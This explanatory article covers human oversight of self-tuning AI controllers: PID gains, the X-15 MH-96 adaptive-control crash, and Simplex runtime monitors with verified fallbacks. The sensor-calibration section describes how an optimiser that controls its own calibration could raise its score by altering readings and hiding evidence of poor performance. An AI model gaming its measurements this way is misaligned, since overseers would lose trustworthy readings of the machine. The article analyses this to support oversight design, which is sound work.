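# Human oversight of physical hardware whose AI controller tunes its own settings

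## How a controller tunes itself and what there is to oversee

A self-tuning controller changes its own parameters while the machine is running, either by a fixed adaptation rule or by learning from data. Engineers build such controllers because parts wear and surroundings change, so parameter values that suited a machine in spring may be wrong by autumn. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, date the field of adaptive control to the 1960s, with early experiments on high-performance aircraft and industrial plants. The methods now include neural networks and language models, and the hardware includes cooling plants, quantum processors and fusion experiments. Human oversight of these machines means people can understand what the controller is doing, check it while it acts, and take over safely when it fails.

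### The feedback loop and its adjustable parts

Most of this hardware runs on feedback loops. In a building's chilled-water system, for example, a sensor measures the water temperature, and the controller compares the reading with the setpoint, the target temperature, say 7 °C. The controller uses the difference, called the error, to compute a command, and an actuator (here a valve) carries it out. The water warms or cools, the sensor takes another reading, and the cycle repeats. A chilled-water loop may need a correction every few seconds, while faster machines need thousands a second.

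The size of each correction depends on numbers called gains. The most common industrial controller, the PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller, has three. One multiplies the present error, another the error accumulated so far, and the third the rate at which the error is changing. The machine is slow to reach its setpoint if the gains are too low, but if they are too high, it overshoots, corrects back too far, and may swing more widely each time.

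An AI system can act on this loop in three places. It can change the setpoint, for example from 7 °C to 9 °C, and leave the loop to reach it as usual. It can change the gains, which alters how the machine moves towards any target. Or it can change the calibration, the parameter values at which instruments read correctly and actuators do what the controller commands. One such value is the correction that a thermometer's electronics add to its raw signal.

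### Four ways of choosing the numbers

In model-reference adaptive control, engineers write a reference model, a simple equation for how the machine should respond. At every step, the controller measures how far the machine has departed from that model and adjusts its gains by a fixed formula to reduce the gap. *Regret Analysis* (2025) credits the first use to Whitaker, who used gradient descent to update the control parameters in real time. In a simulation by Vernade and colleagues, the damping of a mechanical system falls a hundredfold partway through the run. The gains change rapidly, and the output keeps following its target. Under the method's assumptions, the tracking error provably shrinks towards zero. However, the gains need not converge to their ideal values, so an engineer cannot treat them as a measurement of the machine.

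**Bayesian optimisation** treats the machine as a black box. The tuner runs the machine for a set period with one choice of parameters, computes a score, and fits a statistical model of how the score depends on the parameters. It then chooses the next settings to try by weighing those with good predicted scores against those whose scores are uncertain. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses the method to tune one gain of a cart that balances a pole, with 30 seconds of data per trial, and reaches a near-optimal value after five iterations. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 papers that applied the method to physical hardware and reports that it usually handles fewer than ten interpretable parameters.

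The trials carry risk. *Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation* (2026) warns that many candidate gains cause instability, violent overshoot or an actuator stuck at its limit, and adds a detector that stops such trials early. "Safe" versions of the method try only settings that, according to the statistical model, fall within the permitted range with high probability. But Stenger and colleagues found that in most practical applications engineers set the width of that safety margin by rule of thumb, which often voids the theoretical guarantee, although the search remains cautious.

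**Reinforcement learning.** The controller learns a policy, a rule that maps sensor readings to actions, by trial and error against a numerical reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network with thousands or millions of parameters. Training typically takes millions of interactions, so much of it happens in simulators. Schoellig and colleagues list the guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning, which builds no model of the machine, as "none intrinsic". Industry has responded by limiting what the learned part controls. *"Reinforcement Learning" Fuels the Rise of Adaptive Controllers* (Electronic Design, 2026), a trade magazine article, describes a common arrangement in which an ordinary PID controller stays in the loop and a learned agent adjusts its gains. According to the article, letting the agent drive actuators directly is rarely acceptable where safety is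 critical.

**Language-model agents.** *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) has language models tune loops as an engineer would. The models observe the response, diagnose what is wrong with it, adjust the gains, and validate the result in the closed loop. The paper cautions that a model trained only to output gains may reproduce its training examples without learning how stability and engineering limits affect the choice. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, present such models as an aid to control engineers, not a replacement for them.

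### Which controllers go on learning

According to Vernade and colleagues, reinforcement-learning algorithms in current practice usually learn a fixed policy, which engineers then deploy unchanged. Electronic Design's statement that these systems "continuously update their control policy" is therefore too broad. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation also stops after a set number of trials, and engineers install the best parameters found. A time-varying version keeps tracking the best settings as actuators wear, and has to identify which old data no longer apply. Adaptive rules keep adjusting the settings for as long as the machine runs. A language model's weights normally stay fixed during use, but an agent left in the loop can keep changing the gains.

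A controller that has stopped learning may still change its own settings. When a fixed policy sets the gains of a PID controller, the gains can change every minute even though the policy never does. An overseer needs to know which of the two is fixed, the policy or the gains.

Freezing a controller's settings can hurt its performance when the hardware changes. Vernade and colleagues measured this on the Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner used as a benchmark. They trained a policy for a million time steps and then deployed it without further learning. After 200,000 steps they halved the damping in all six joints, as lubrication might. The policy kept applying torques suited to the old friction, and its performance dropped drastically. Performance recovered when they placed an adaptive controller between a fixed policy and the joints. However, they had to use a very small adaptation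 step size to prevent instability, clamp a gain within narrow limits, and alter the adaptation rule, which gave up its theoretical guarantees for linear systems.

An overseer can rely on tests of a frozen controller only while the hardware resembles the hardware used in the tests. A controller that keeps learning can adapt as the hardware changes, but after a month its parameters are no longer the ones that anybody tested. Schoellig and colleagues still count continual online learning that preserves its guarantees as an open problem in the field.

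### A gain that was safe until the machine changed

The smallest possible example shows how a setting can be visible and dangerous at once. Let x be the error. At each step the controller issues a correction of k times x, where k is the gain, and the machine responds with strength b, so that the correction removes bkx from the error. What remains is

x(next) = (1 − bk)x.

This closed loop has one variable. For larger machines, control engineers write the loop with matrices. Starting from an error of 1, the one-variable loop behaves as follows.

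| Machine response b | Gain k | Multiplier 1 − bk | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 | under 0.001 |
| 1.0 | 1.8 | −0.8 | −0.80 | 0.64 | −0.51 | 0.11 |
| 1.2 | 1.8 | −1.16 | −1.16 | 1.35 | −1.56 | 4.41 |

With b at 1, a gain of 0.8 settles the machine almost at once. A gain of 1.8 overshoots on every step, but the error shrinks toward zero. If b then drifts to 1.2, the same gain of 1.8 makes the swings grow without limit (in a real machine, until something saturates or breaks).

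The error shrinks only while the product bk is between 0 and 2. At k = 1.8, b must therefore stay below about 1.11, a limit that a rise of about 11 per cent from b = 1 would reach. At k = 0.8, b could rise to 2.5 before the error stopped shrinking. A tuner could reasonably choose 1.8, because the ideal gain, which removes the whole error in one step, is 1/b, or about 1.8 for a machine whose b is 0.56. If the tuner ran its trials on that machine and then stopped, the gain it chose would work very well at first but become hazardous if the machine's response roughly doubled.

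The screen showed k throughout but not b, and the danger lay in the relation between them. The controller could also display an estimate of b, but only from errors logged while the machine was away from its setpoint. The estimate comes from dividing the change in the error by k times the previous error. At the setpoint, successive errors are zero and the calculation yields nothing, so a long, quiet record is weak evidence that the gain is still safe. Accurate estimates require the machine to move enough to reveal its properties, a condition control engineers call persistent excitation. Vernade and colleagues point out that this movement can conflict with the job of holding the machine steady.

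### Four questions of oversight

"Can people oversee this controller?" runs together at least four questions, and the example pulls them apart.

A person can read the settings in the example, because there is only one number and it is on the screen. Bayesian optimisation of a PID controller comes close to this. A neural network that drives the actuators directly is not readable in this way, because nobody could learn anything from a printout of its million weights.

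How easily a person can explain a change in settings depends on the tuning method. With a fixed adaptation rule, an engineer who has the logged errors can recompute each change from the formula. With Bayesian optimisation, the tuner may have been exploring, in which case the new gain was a trial and not necessarily an improvement. Changes made by a reinforcement-learning policy have no comparably short explanation. A language-model agent gives a diagnosis in plain words, but like any other diagnosis, it needs checking against the machine's response.

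*Can a person predict what the settings will do?* In the example, a person can't do this from k alone, because the prediction also needs b. A real machine has many such quantities, and some vary with load or temperature. A person who has the necessary measurements can make the prediction without knowing how the tuner chose the settings. For example, an engineer who measures b at 1.2 knows that a gain of 1.8 will diverge.

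*Can a person intervene in time?* At b = 1.2 and k = 1.8, the error grows tenfold in 16 steps. That takes about a quarter of an hour if the loop acts once a minute, but only 16 milliseconds if it acts a thousand times a second, which is far too fast for a person to react. The operator also needs something safe to switch to. Lowering the gain to 0.8 would bring this machine back under control, provided it has not already left its operating envelope, the range of states and settings in which engineers consider the hardware safe. Some designs switch automatically. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes one that pairs a neural controller with a monitor and a simpler backup.

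Answering one of these questions well does little to answer the others. For example, a complete log may let investigators explain every gain change in an accident, even if no operator could have stopped it.

### When the controller calibrates its own instruments

The example has so far treated x as the true error, but a controller has only a sensor reading. Schoellig and colleagues therefore write the machine's state and the measured output as separate quantities, linked by a function that describes the sensor. Stenger and colleagues define the tuning score entirely from measured outputs and commands. They see this as a strength because nobody has to know the true state or model the machine to tune it, but it also means the score can be no more accurate than the instruments.

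Suppose the AI may also adjust the sensor's offset, d, so that the controller works from a reading y = x − d. The reading obeys the same equation as before, y(next) = (1 − bk)y. With b = 1 and k = 0.8, the reading falls to zero just as quickly, but the machine settles at a true error of d. In the chilled-water loop, if the offset is wrong by two degrees, the screen shows 7 °C when the water in the pipe is at 9 °C. A person can read both the gain and the offset, but the display behaves exactly as predicted, so no alarm goes off.

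A wrong scale causes a different problem. If the sensor multiplies the true error by c, the loop's multiplier becomes 1 − bkc, so changing c affects stability in the same way as changing the gain k. Recalibrating c from 1 to 1.2 destabilises the loop with k = 1.8 exactly as the drift in b did, even though the displayed gain has not changed. Lowering c immediately reduces the reported error, even if the true error stays the same.

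This can happen without a malfunction. If an optimiser is scored on the readings and can change how they are produced, it can raise its score either by improving the machine or by altering the readings. Stenger and colleagues describe a simpler, related problem, in which a tuner set to minimise a controller's energy use, with no limit on tracking error, would do best by setting every gain to zero. The poor tracking would still show up in the measurements, but a tuner that also controls calibration can remove that evidence.

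Forbidding self-calibration is seldom practical, because sensors drift, and a controller that relies on a drifting sensor will also hold the machine in the wrong state. But a correct recalibration and a false one can look the same inside the loop, because the reading returns to zero in both cases. To tell them apart, someone needs a measurement that the AI cannot adjust, such as a second thermometer on a separate circuit or the temperature of the equipment that the water cools.

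## The X-15 crash of 1967: a flight controller that set its own gains

On 15 November 1967, the rocket plane X-15-3 broke apart over the Californian desert, killing its pilot, Major Michael J. Adams of the US Air Force. A B-52 bomber released each X-15 at 45,000 feet, and the plane could then exceed six times the speed of sound and climb above 350,000 feet, where there is almost no air. On two of the three X-15s, the pilot selected the stability system's gains, but the X-15-3 had the MH-96, a Honeywell controller that adjusted its own gains in flight. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call the crash the only loss of crew on an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

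The MH-96 was adaptive electronics, not AI. Its circuits followed one fixed rule, with no neural network or training. But it changed its own operating parameters with a pilot aboard, and the pilot had to take over when it failed.

### How the MH-96 found its gain

An aircraft's tail surfaces work by deflecting air, so their effect depends on dynamic pressure, which rises with air density and speed. On the X-15 it ranged from almost zero to 1,889 pounds per square foot. A gain that suits thin air is therefore far too high lower down. Engineers can measure the air and look up a suitable gain in a table, but the MH-96 did without air measurements. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains the method, which ran continuously:

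1. A small circuit called the model converted the pilot's stick movement into the rate of pitch or roll that the aircraft should have. The model responded with a time constant of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll.
2. The controller subtracted the aircraft's actual rate from the model's, multiplied the difference by the gain, and moved the tail surfaces accordingly.
3. A gain changer measured any small, rapid oscillation in the loop. While the oscillation stayed below a preset size, the gain changer raised the gain.
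4. At the "critical" gain, on the verge of instability, the loop began to oscillate steadily, which engineers call a limit cycle. If the oscillation grew past the preset size, the gain changer lowered the gain.

In 2008, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, wrote the gain changer's input as

y = |Gδ| − s.

Here δ is the controller's command to the tail surface, G is a filter that passes only the frequencies at which instability would appear, and s is the permitted size of oscillation. The gain rises when y is negative and falls when y is positive.

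In terms of the one-variable loop, the MH-96 adjusted the gain k without ever estimating b. It kept raising k until the loop came close to its limit. That limit changed with air density, and k changed with it. The small oscillation also supplied the excitation that a quiet loop lacks.

The gain also determined when the aircraft used its reaction controls, small rocket motors that turned it in thin air. The tail surfaces have almost no effect in near-vacuum, so the gain climbed to its maximum there. The MH-96 used the high gain as a sign of thin air and engaged the rockets.

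This method worked only if the filtered signal reflected the loop's own stability. Electrical noise, turbulence and the pilot's stick movements could also produce a signal in that band, and the gain then fell when it should not have. NASA published one flight record in which electrical noise cut the gains so far that the pilot switched from the automatic rockets to the manual ones.

The gain could also stay too high. A large command could push the electronics to their limits, which kept the gain changer from detecting the small oscillation, so the gain went on rising. The loop became unstable, and the oscillation grew until the tail surfaces were moving as fast as their actuators allowed, 26 degrees per second, and then sustained itself. The same two surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so when pitch used all the available movement, none was left for roll, and on two flights the X-15-3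 briefly became uncontrollable in roll. Slack in the mechanical linkage caused a milder version of the problem on re-entry, when the gain stayed at its maximum for a while after it should have dropped.

### What a pilot could feel

The MH-96 flew 65 times, and pilots mostly rated it about the same as the fixed-gain system in the other two aircraft. They rated it higher in thin air, where its high gain damped the aircraft's swings early in re-entry. In a simulator, it kept the handling acceptable even after engineers changed the aerodynamics so much that nobody could fly the aircraft unaided.

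Those simulator results came from a system operating near its critical gain. NASA found that the MH-96 was not near that gain most of the time in flight, and that pilots usually couldn't tell the difference. Pilots also generally didn't notice when an electronic component broke, because the duplicate circuits and the adjusting gain compensated for it.

The controller also removed familiar cues. An aircraft's nose normally drops as it slows, and its balance changes when the landing gear comes down. The MH-96 cancelled both effects. Pilots liked the automatic correction but were uncomfortable without the cues. A controller that compensates well can be harder to oversee, because the pilot may feel nothing unusual until the controller has no margin left.

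### Flight 3-65

The *X-15 Flight Request* for 31 October called for the MH-96 in "Adaptive" and the reaction controls in "Auto". The aircraft was to reach about 250,000 feet and carry several experiments, including a motor-driven probe in a wingtip pod that would be operating on a high-altitude flight for the first time. Management had not required environmental testing of such equipment, because it did not count as flight-critical.

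In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstructed the flight from the January 1968 report of an Air Force–NASA board.

| Time | In the aircraft | From the ground |
|---|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The X-15-3 leaves the B-52 and ignites its engine | |
| 10:31:07 | The probe's motor starts arcing at about 90,000 feet | "Right on track" (10:31:13) |
| 10:31:28 | Adams reports computer and instrument malfunction lights | The flight controller acknowledges |
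| 10:31:34 | Adams changes the mode of his attitude display and the source of its data | |
| 10:31:40–10:32:00 | Adams rocks the wings for an experiment; a slow yaw to the right begins | "On heading, on profile" (10:31:50) |
| 10:32:26 | Adams reports that the pitch and roll dampers have disengaged | The flight controller acknowledges |
| 10:33:05 | Adams takes direct control of the rockets with the left-hand stick | "Real good shape" (10:33:25) |
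| 10:33:39 | Adams calls the controls "squirrelly" | |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin | A request to put the experiment away and turn the camera on (10:34:03) |
| 10:34:30 | The spin ends after three turns, in an inverted dive | |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 enters a limit cycle | |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft starts to break up | |

The arcing lasted 2 minutes 46 seconds. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, it made the reaction-control rockets twitch and then shut off, and it disturbed the inertial system, which supplied the cockpit with attitude, speed and height. The *X-15 Operations Flight Report* adds that the dampers, the part of the controller that resists unwanted rotation, tripped out and then reset. Barshi and colleagues describe the rocket control during the wing-rock as intermittent. The gain rule would produce this if electrical noise kept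 lowering the gain, though a direct effect on the rockets would look much the same.

At the top of the climb, about 266,000 feet, the nose pointed 15 degrees to the right of its correct heading. The drift paused there, then resumed until the aircraft was descending with its nose at right angles to its flight path. It entered a spin at about Mach 5.

Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, but the aircraft was upside down and diving at Mach 4.7. Seven seconds later the tail surfaces began swinging back and forth at their maximum rate. The controller should have reduced its gain steeply during the descent, because the air at 65,000 feet, where the aircraft broke up, is more than ten times as dense as at 118,000. With the surfaces at their rate limit, the oscillation sustained itself, and the controller could no longer damp the aircraft's motion. The loads reached 15 g vertically and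 8 g sideways.

### What the instruments and the ground crew missed

Adams flew mainly by the attitude director indicator, an instrument at the centre of the panel that showed pitch, roll and yaw. It had a normal mode and a precision mode, which pilots used only occasionally. At 10:31:34 he selected the precision mode. When he later took the left-hand stick, his movements fitted the normal mode, which suggests that he was misreading the display. He had also switched the source of several readings to the inertial system while its malfunction lights were on. The lights meant that the data might be wrong, but he had no reliable backup for that system at high altitude.

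People on the ground had more information. All the telemetry became erratic as soon as the arcing began. One controller noticed that the altitude and speed in the telemetry disagreed with the radar. Another saw the pitch and roll servos moving more than usual during the wing-rock and told the flight controller that Adams was having a control problem. The main radio calls to Adams that Barshi and colleagues list include none of this. Thirty-six seconds before Adams reported the spin, the flight controller was still telling him he was in good shape.

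The reassurance may have been accurate about the aircraft's path, which radar tracks. But radar does not show where the nose is pointing, and in near-vacuum an aircraft follows almost the same arc whichever way it points. The radar did show that the telemetry was bad, but it could not show the heading error, which was the more urgent problem.

### The controller's share of the blame

According to Barshi and colleagues, the arcing set off the accident, and the spin followed because neither the aircraft's design nor the ground crew alerted Adams to a possible control problem. They think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if the ground crew had aborted it when the malfunctions appeared. Adams did not correct the yaw after taking the left-hand stick. While his workload was extremely high, he also forgot to disengage the MH-96, a step the procedure required.

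The pilot's state of mind remains in dispute. The 1968 board speculated that he was prone to spatial disorientation, and NASA (2015) still says in a history of the programme that the faulty instruments may have disoriented him. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected his flying during the boost or the experiments. If they are right, some of the blame shifts from the pilot to the displays. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, also point to oversights in the design of the pilot-machine interface.

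The MH-96 contributed to the crash in two ways. Its design allowed a fault in the controller to interfere with the pilot's own control, and after the aircraft recovered from the spin, the controller produced an oscillation that helped destroy it. Both accounts link this oscillation to the break-up, but they differ on how it led there. Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the loads from the rapidly oscillating tail surfaces. NASA's 1971 account emphasises the loss of damping, which let the aircraft's post-spin motions continue until they exceeded its structural limits.

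Such oscillations could also occur without adaptation. Tremant (1962), in *Operational Experiences and Characteristics of the X-15 Flight Control System*, reported a limit cycle, mainly in roll, with the ordinary stability system at high gain and high dynamic pressure. With that system, the pilot chose the gain and could reduce it. The MH-96 also let the pilot switch a channel to fixed gain, and an oscillation in yaw disappeared when the pilot did so on the system's first flight, in 1961. Barshi and colleagues conclude that Adams would probably have prevented the final limit cycle if he had disengaged the system when he changed sticks.

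The ground crew had two and a half minutes to intervene between the first report of malfunction lights and the report of the spin. Once the limit cycle began, Adams had 17 seconds to respond, and Orr and colleagues say that the accelerations incapacitated him, so a manual override was of little use by then.

### The accident in simulation

Dydek and colleagues built a computer model of the X-15 and the MH-96 to see how the crash might have happened and whether a modern adaptive controller would have prevented it. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface, 80 seconds into the run. Under MH-96 control, the simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, stayed around 15 degrees off, left its planned path near the peak and went into a spinning dive.

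They then replaced the MH-96 with a new controller. It started from gains that engineers had calculated in advance for ten points along the planned flight, and an adaptive part added corrections when the aircraft departed from a reference model. The corrections had an upper bound. The new controller also handled saturation differently, by adapting to

e(u) = e − e(Δ),

where e is the total error and e(Δ) is the part that arises because an actuator has reached its limit. This addresses a weakness of the MH-96, whose gain could rise when saturation hid the oscillation. Given the same failure, the new controller completed the manoeuvre, although the damaged surface could deliver the equivalent of only 6 degrees of deflection instead of 30. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), they developed the approach further, basing it on Lyapunov stability, a method of proof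 that uses an energy-like quantity which the controller must keep from growing.

Unlike the MH-96, the new controller needs accurate knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics for its ten sets of gains. Its stability proof also relies on a linear approximation around the planned trajectory, so the proof offers little assurance once an aircraft is spinning.

The 2008 paper claims that with a modern controller every one of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely, but its simulation cannot support this. The simulation tested one planned trajectory, with and without one assumed failure, a weakened tail surface, whereas the real disturbance upset the instruments, dampers and rockets. The team had no recorded flight data from the crash, only a history based on the radio transcript, and the model did not reproduce the excessive wing-rock or the recovery from the spin. A simple feedback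 loop on speed and altitude stood in for the pilot, so the simulation could not account for a pilot misreading a display.

Two further gaps matter more. First, the model's only controls were the engine and the tail surfaces. It had no reaction-control rockets, but the real heading error grew at heights where little else could turn the aircraft. Second, the new controller needs the angle of attack and the sideslip angle (how far the nose points above and to the side of the oncoming air). NASA's 1971 report called the indications of both unreliable at high altitude, and on Adams's flight they came from an inertial system whose malfunction light was already on. Better adaptation might have kept the gain under control during the dive, but it would have relied on the same doubtful measurements as the pilot.

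## A trusted backup controller and an independent safety system

The X-15-3 had a simpler mode with fixed gains, but Adams had to select it himself while his workload was already extreme. In the Simplex architecture, software makes the switch. An unverified high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, runs the machine, and a simpler controller that engineers have verified serves as the fallback. A runtime monitor transfers control to the fallback before the machine reaches a state from which the fallback can't recover it.

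*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presents Simplex as a way to change the software of a running plant. It describes a line manager who refused an improvement that had worked in a pilot plant, because the last change to the control code had stopped the whole process. Running copies of a program on several computers and taking a majority vote does not solve this problem. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old version outvotes the new one, and if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new version takes down the system. In Simplex, the old and new versions need not agree, as long as both satisfy the same safety requirements.

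Crenshaw (2008) describes the idea as combining two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other. Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates it with sorting. A fast sorting program that nobody can verify runs first, and a small verified program checks that its output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead, so the result is always right. Machine commands are harder to check because often nobody can say whether a single command is correct, but a monitor can calculate where the command would take the machine. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and allow the rest without proof that they are correct.

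According to Sha, the Boeing 777 works on this principle. It carries a complex set of control laws written for that aircraft and a simpler set derived from the 747's, which had been used for over 25 years. While the complex set is in control, the aircraft should stay within conditions where the simpler set could keep it stable.

### The states from which the fallback can recover

A machine can be within its safety limits and already beyond rescue. Suppose an error x grows by 10 per cent at every step if nothing corrects it, and the fallback can remove at most 1 per step:

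x(next) = 1.1x − u, with u between −1 and 1.

At x = 9, the strongest correction reduces the error to 8.9, and it keeps falling from there. At x = 11, the error rises to 11.1 despite the strongest correction. The fallback can therefore recover from any error smaller than 10. If damage begins at 12, a machine with an error of 11 is still undamaged, but the fallback can no longer prevent the damage.

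Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, give a general definition. The recoverable set A contains every state x₀ that passes two tests under the fallback:

A = {x₀ : for all λ in Λ, x(t) stays in S at all times and x(t) → E}.

Here S is the set of safe states, E is a small region around the target, and Λ is the range of conditions the machine may encounter, such as load or road curvature.

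The monitor has to apply this test to the next state as well as the current one. At x = 9 the machine is recoverable, but if the AI issues u = −1, the error jumps to 10.9, and switching to the fallback at the next step is too late. Drift can also shrink the set of recoverable states. If the error starts growing by 12.5 per cent a step, the fallback can recover only from errors below 8. It can then no longer recover a machine at 9, but a monitor that still uses the old limit of 10 reports no problem.

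For one variable, arithmetic is enough to find the set. For several, engineers usually look for an energy-like function V(x) = xᵀPx, where the matrix P sets how much each variable counts. If the fallback makes V fall everywhere in the region where V is less than some number c, no path that starts there can leave while the fallback is in control. The region is an ellipsoid, and an optimiser searches for a large one that lies within the safety limits. At run time the monitor only has to calculate V and compare it with c, which took less than half a microsecond on the hardware that Nesti and colleagues used.

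An ellipsoid often fits the true recoverable set badly, so Jäger and colleagues enlarge it in a second stage. They divide the surrounding states into cells. For each cell, they calculate a tube that contains every path the machine could take from that cell under the fallback over the next 3.5 seconds. If the tube stays within the safety limits and enters the ellipsoid, the cell joins the recoverable set. Otherwise the algorithm splits the cell and tests the parts. Verifying one fallback this way took about 100 minutes on a laptop for a robot with two state variables. Nesti and colleagues warn that such calculations scale poorly to machines with many variables, which would include most industrial plants.

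### Replacing the controller or altering one command

A safety filter leaves the AI in charge and changes a command only if it would break a constraint, and then by as little as possible. In the example with x = 9 and u = −1, a bare filter would replace the command with −0.1, the nearest one that keeps the next error at 10 or less. The machine would then sit on the edge of the recoverable set, where the strongest correction can only hold it in place. Simplex would instead apply +1 and keep correcting until the error was small. Practical filters reduce this problem with a control barrier function, a formula that limits how fast the machine may approach the edge.

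Filters must also solve an optimisation problem in every control period. Jäger and colleagues point out that for many nonlinear machines nobody can guarantee that the solver will finish in time, and that conflicting constraints or actuator limits may leave the problem with no solution. Near the boundary, a filter may switch on and off rapidly, which wears out actuators.

Blending the two controllers gives smoother commands:

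u = (1 − σ)u(AI) + σu(fallback),

where σ rises from 0 to 1 as the machine nears the boundary. But the two commands can cancel each other. If the AI steers left around a pillar and the fallback steers right, their average may drive straight into it.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, suggest combining a filter for single bad commands with a switch to a fallback controller when the assumptions behind the AI no longer hold. This suits self-tuning controllers. A filter may be enough for one risky trial during Bayesian optimisation, but if drift has made the gains unstable, every later command is suspect and the fallback should take over.

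### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues tested Simplex on two machines. In both, software called a hypervisor divided one chip into two isolated virtual machines. The neural network ran in one. The monitor and fallback ran in the other, the trusted side, which also read the safety-critical sensors and drove the motors. The network could send commands to the trusted side but could not access the motors directly.

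The first machine was a Furuta pendulum, a rod that has to balance upright at the end of a rotating arm. Every 2 milliseconds the monitor calculated an instability index, which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set. It switched to the fallback when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network only when the index fell below 0.1, so that the two controllers would not alternate rapidly. After a push, the network drove the pendulum towards instability, the fallback steadied it, and the network resumed control.

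The monitor also switched if the network's commands stopped arriving. This was a real possibility because the slowest of 10,000 round trips to the network took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. The team left out the one-step look-ahead to save computing time, arguing that the estimated set was much smaller than the true one. No failure occurred in their experiments. They also sampled the edge of the set in simulation while varying the model's parameters by 5 per cent, and found no unrecoverable states. A machine whose parameters drift by more than 5 per cent would need a new test.

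The second machine was a small four-wheeled rover in a corridor. Its monitor used distances from a laser scanner to limit speed to 1.5 metres a second in an outer zone and 1 metre a second closer in. In the nearest zone, it stopped the rover until a person acknowledged the stop. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The monitor cut the rover's speed on both bends, and the rover still reached the end of the corridor.

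The tests used simple tasks and small networks, and neither network was tuning itself at the time. But they do show that the switch can work on cheap hardware at the speeds these machines need.

### Wrong models and unsafe handovers

The recoverable set is calculated from a model of the machine, so a proof based on a wrong model may overstate the machine's safety. Jäger and colleagues measured this effect using a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. They reversed the main controller's steering commands and let the monitor intervene. In a simulation that matched the model exactly, looking one step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough to keep the robot within the limit, and the largest deviation across 4,000 runs was 0.98 metres.

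They then repeated the test in a simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise and on the real robot. The table gives the largest deviation, in metres, from a circular path.

| Look-ahead | Simulator, one fallback | Real robot, one fallback | Real robot, two fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 | 11.44 | 10.82 |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 | 2.31 | 1.96 |
| 0.50 s | 0.81 | 0.94 | 1.11 |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

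The real robot strayed more than 11 metres when it used the look-ahead that was sufficient in theory. A longer look-ahead fixed this, but the team found the length by trial, so the result is no longer a proof. They propose adding wheel slip and actuator delay to the verified model. Zheng and colleagues say more generally that a threshold engineers calibrate by testing provides evidence but not a formal guarantee. If the hardware drifts, the test results also go out of date, so engineers would have to measure the machine's response again at intervals and recalculate the set.

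The two-fallback column shows a problem with handing over control. The first fallback could recover from more states and the second usually finished the job faster, so the team let the monitor switch between them during a rescue. At a look-ahead of 0.5 seconds, three of 43 interventions broke the 1-metre limit, and the team traced the violations to direct switches to the second fallback. Each fallback used alone had stayed within the limit at that look-ahead.

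The usual remedies are to leave a gap between the thresholds for switching away from the AI and back to it, as on the pendulum, and to return control to the AI only close to the target. Jäger and colleagues used both, then let a neural network drive the robot around an urban test track with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. In three runs the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path, and the longest intervention during normal driving lasted about a second.

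Self-tuning adds a handover risk that these tests did not cover. In the arrangement that Electronic Design described, an AI agent adjusts the gains of an ordinary PID controller. That controller cannot serve as the fallback while it still uses the agent's gains. Before the handover, the monitor must load gains that engineers have verified and reset the accumulated error, which may be stale. Sha counts human operators among the components that nobody can verify, so the monitor should keep checking commands after a person takes over.

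### Switching too soon

A monitor that switches to the backup controller at the slightest sign of trouble keeps the machine safe but can keep it from doing its job. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a driving simulator. Its safety layer used a laser scanner and a simple geometric method to find obstacles, and braked to a stop if the AI had missed one. With an obstacle in the car's own lane, the AI alone crashed in all ten runs, and the safety layer prevented every crash. With the obstacle in the next lane, where it posed no danger, the AI alone finished all ten runs, but the safety layer still braked and the car finished only one.

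The team then let the safety layer use the AI's estimate of the lane boundaries. For an obstacle in the next lane, it now released the throttle instead of braking, and the car finished seven of ten runs, still without a collision. In a second simulator, the safety layer sent the AI's planner the location of the obstacle the AI had missed, so that the planner could propose a new route before any emergency stop. The car completed 29 of 39 runs.

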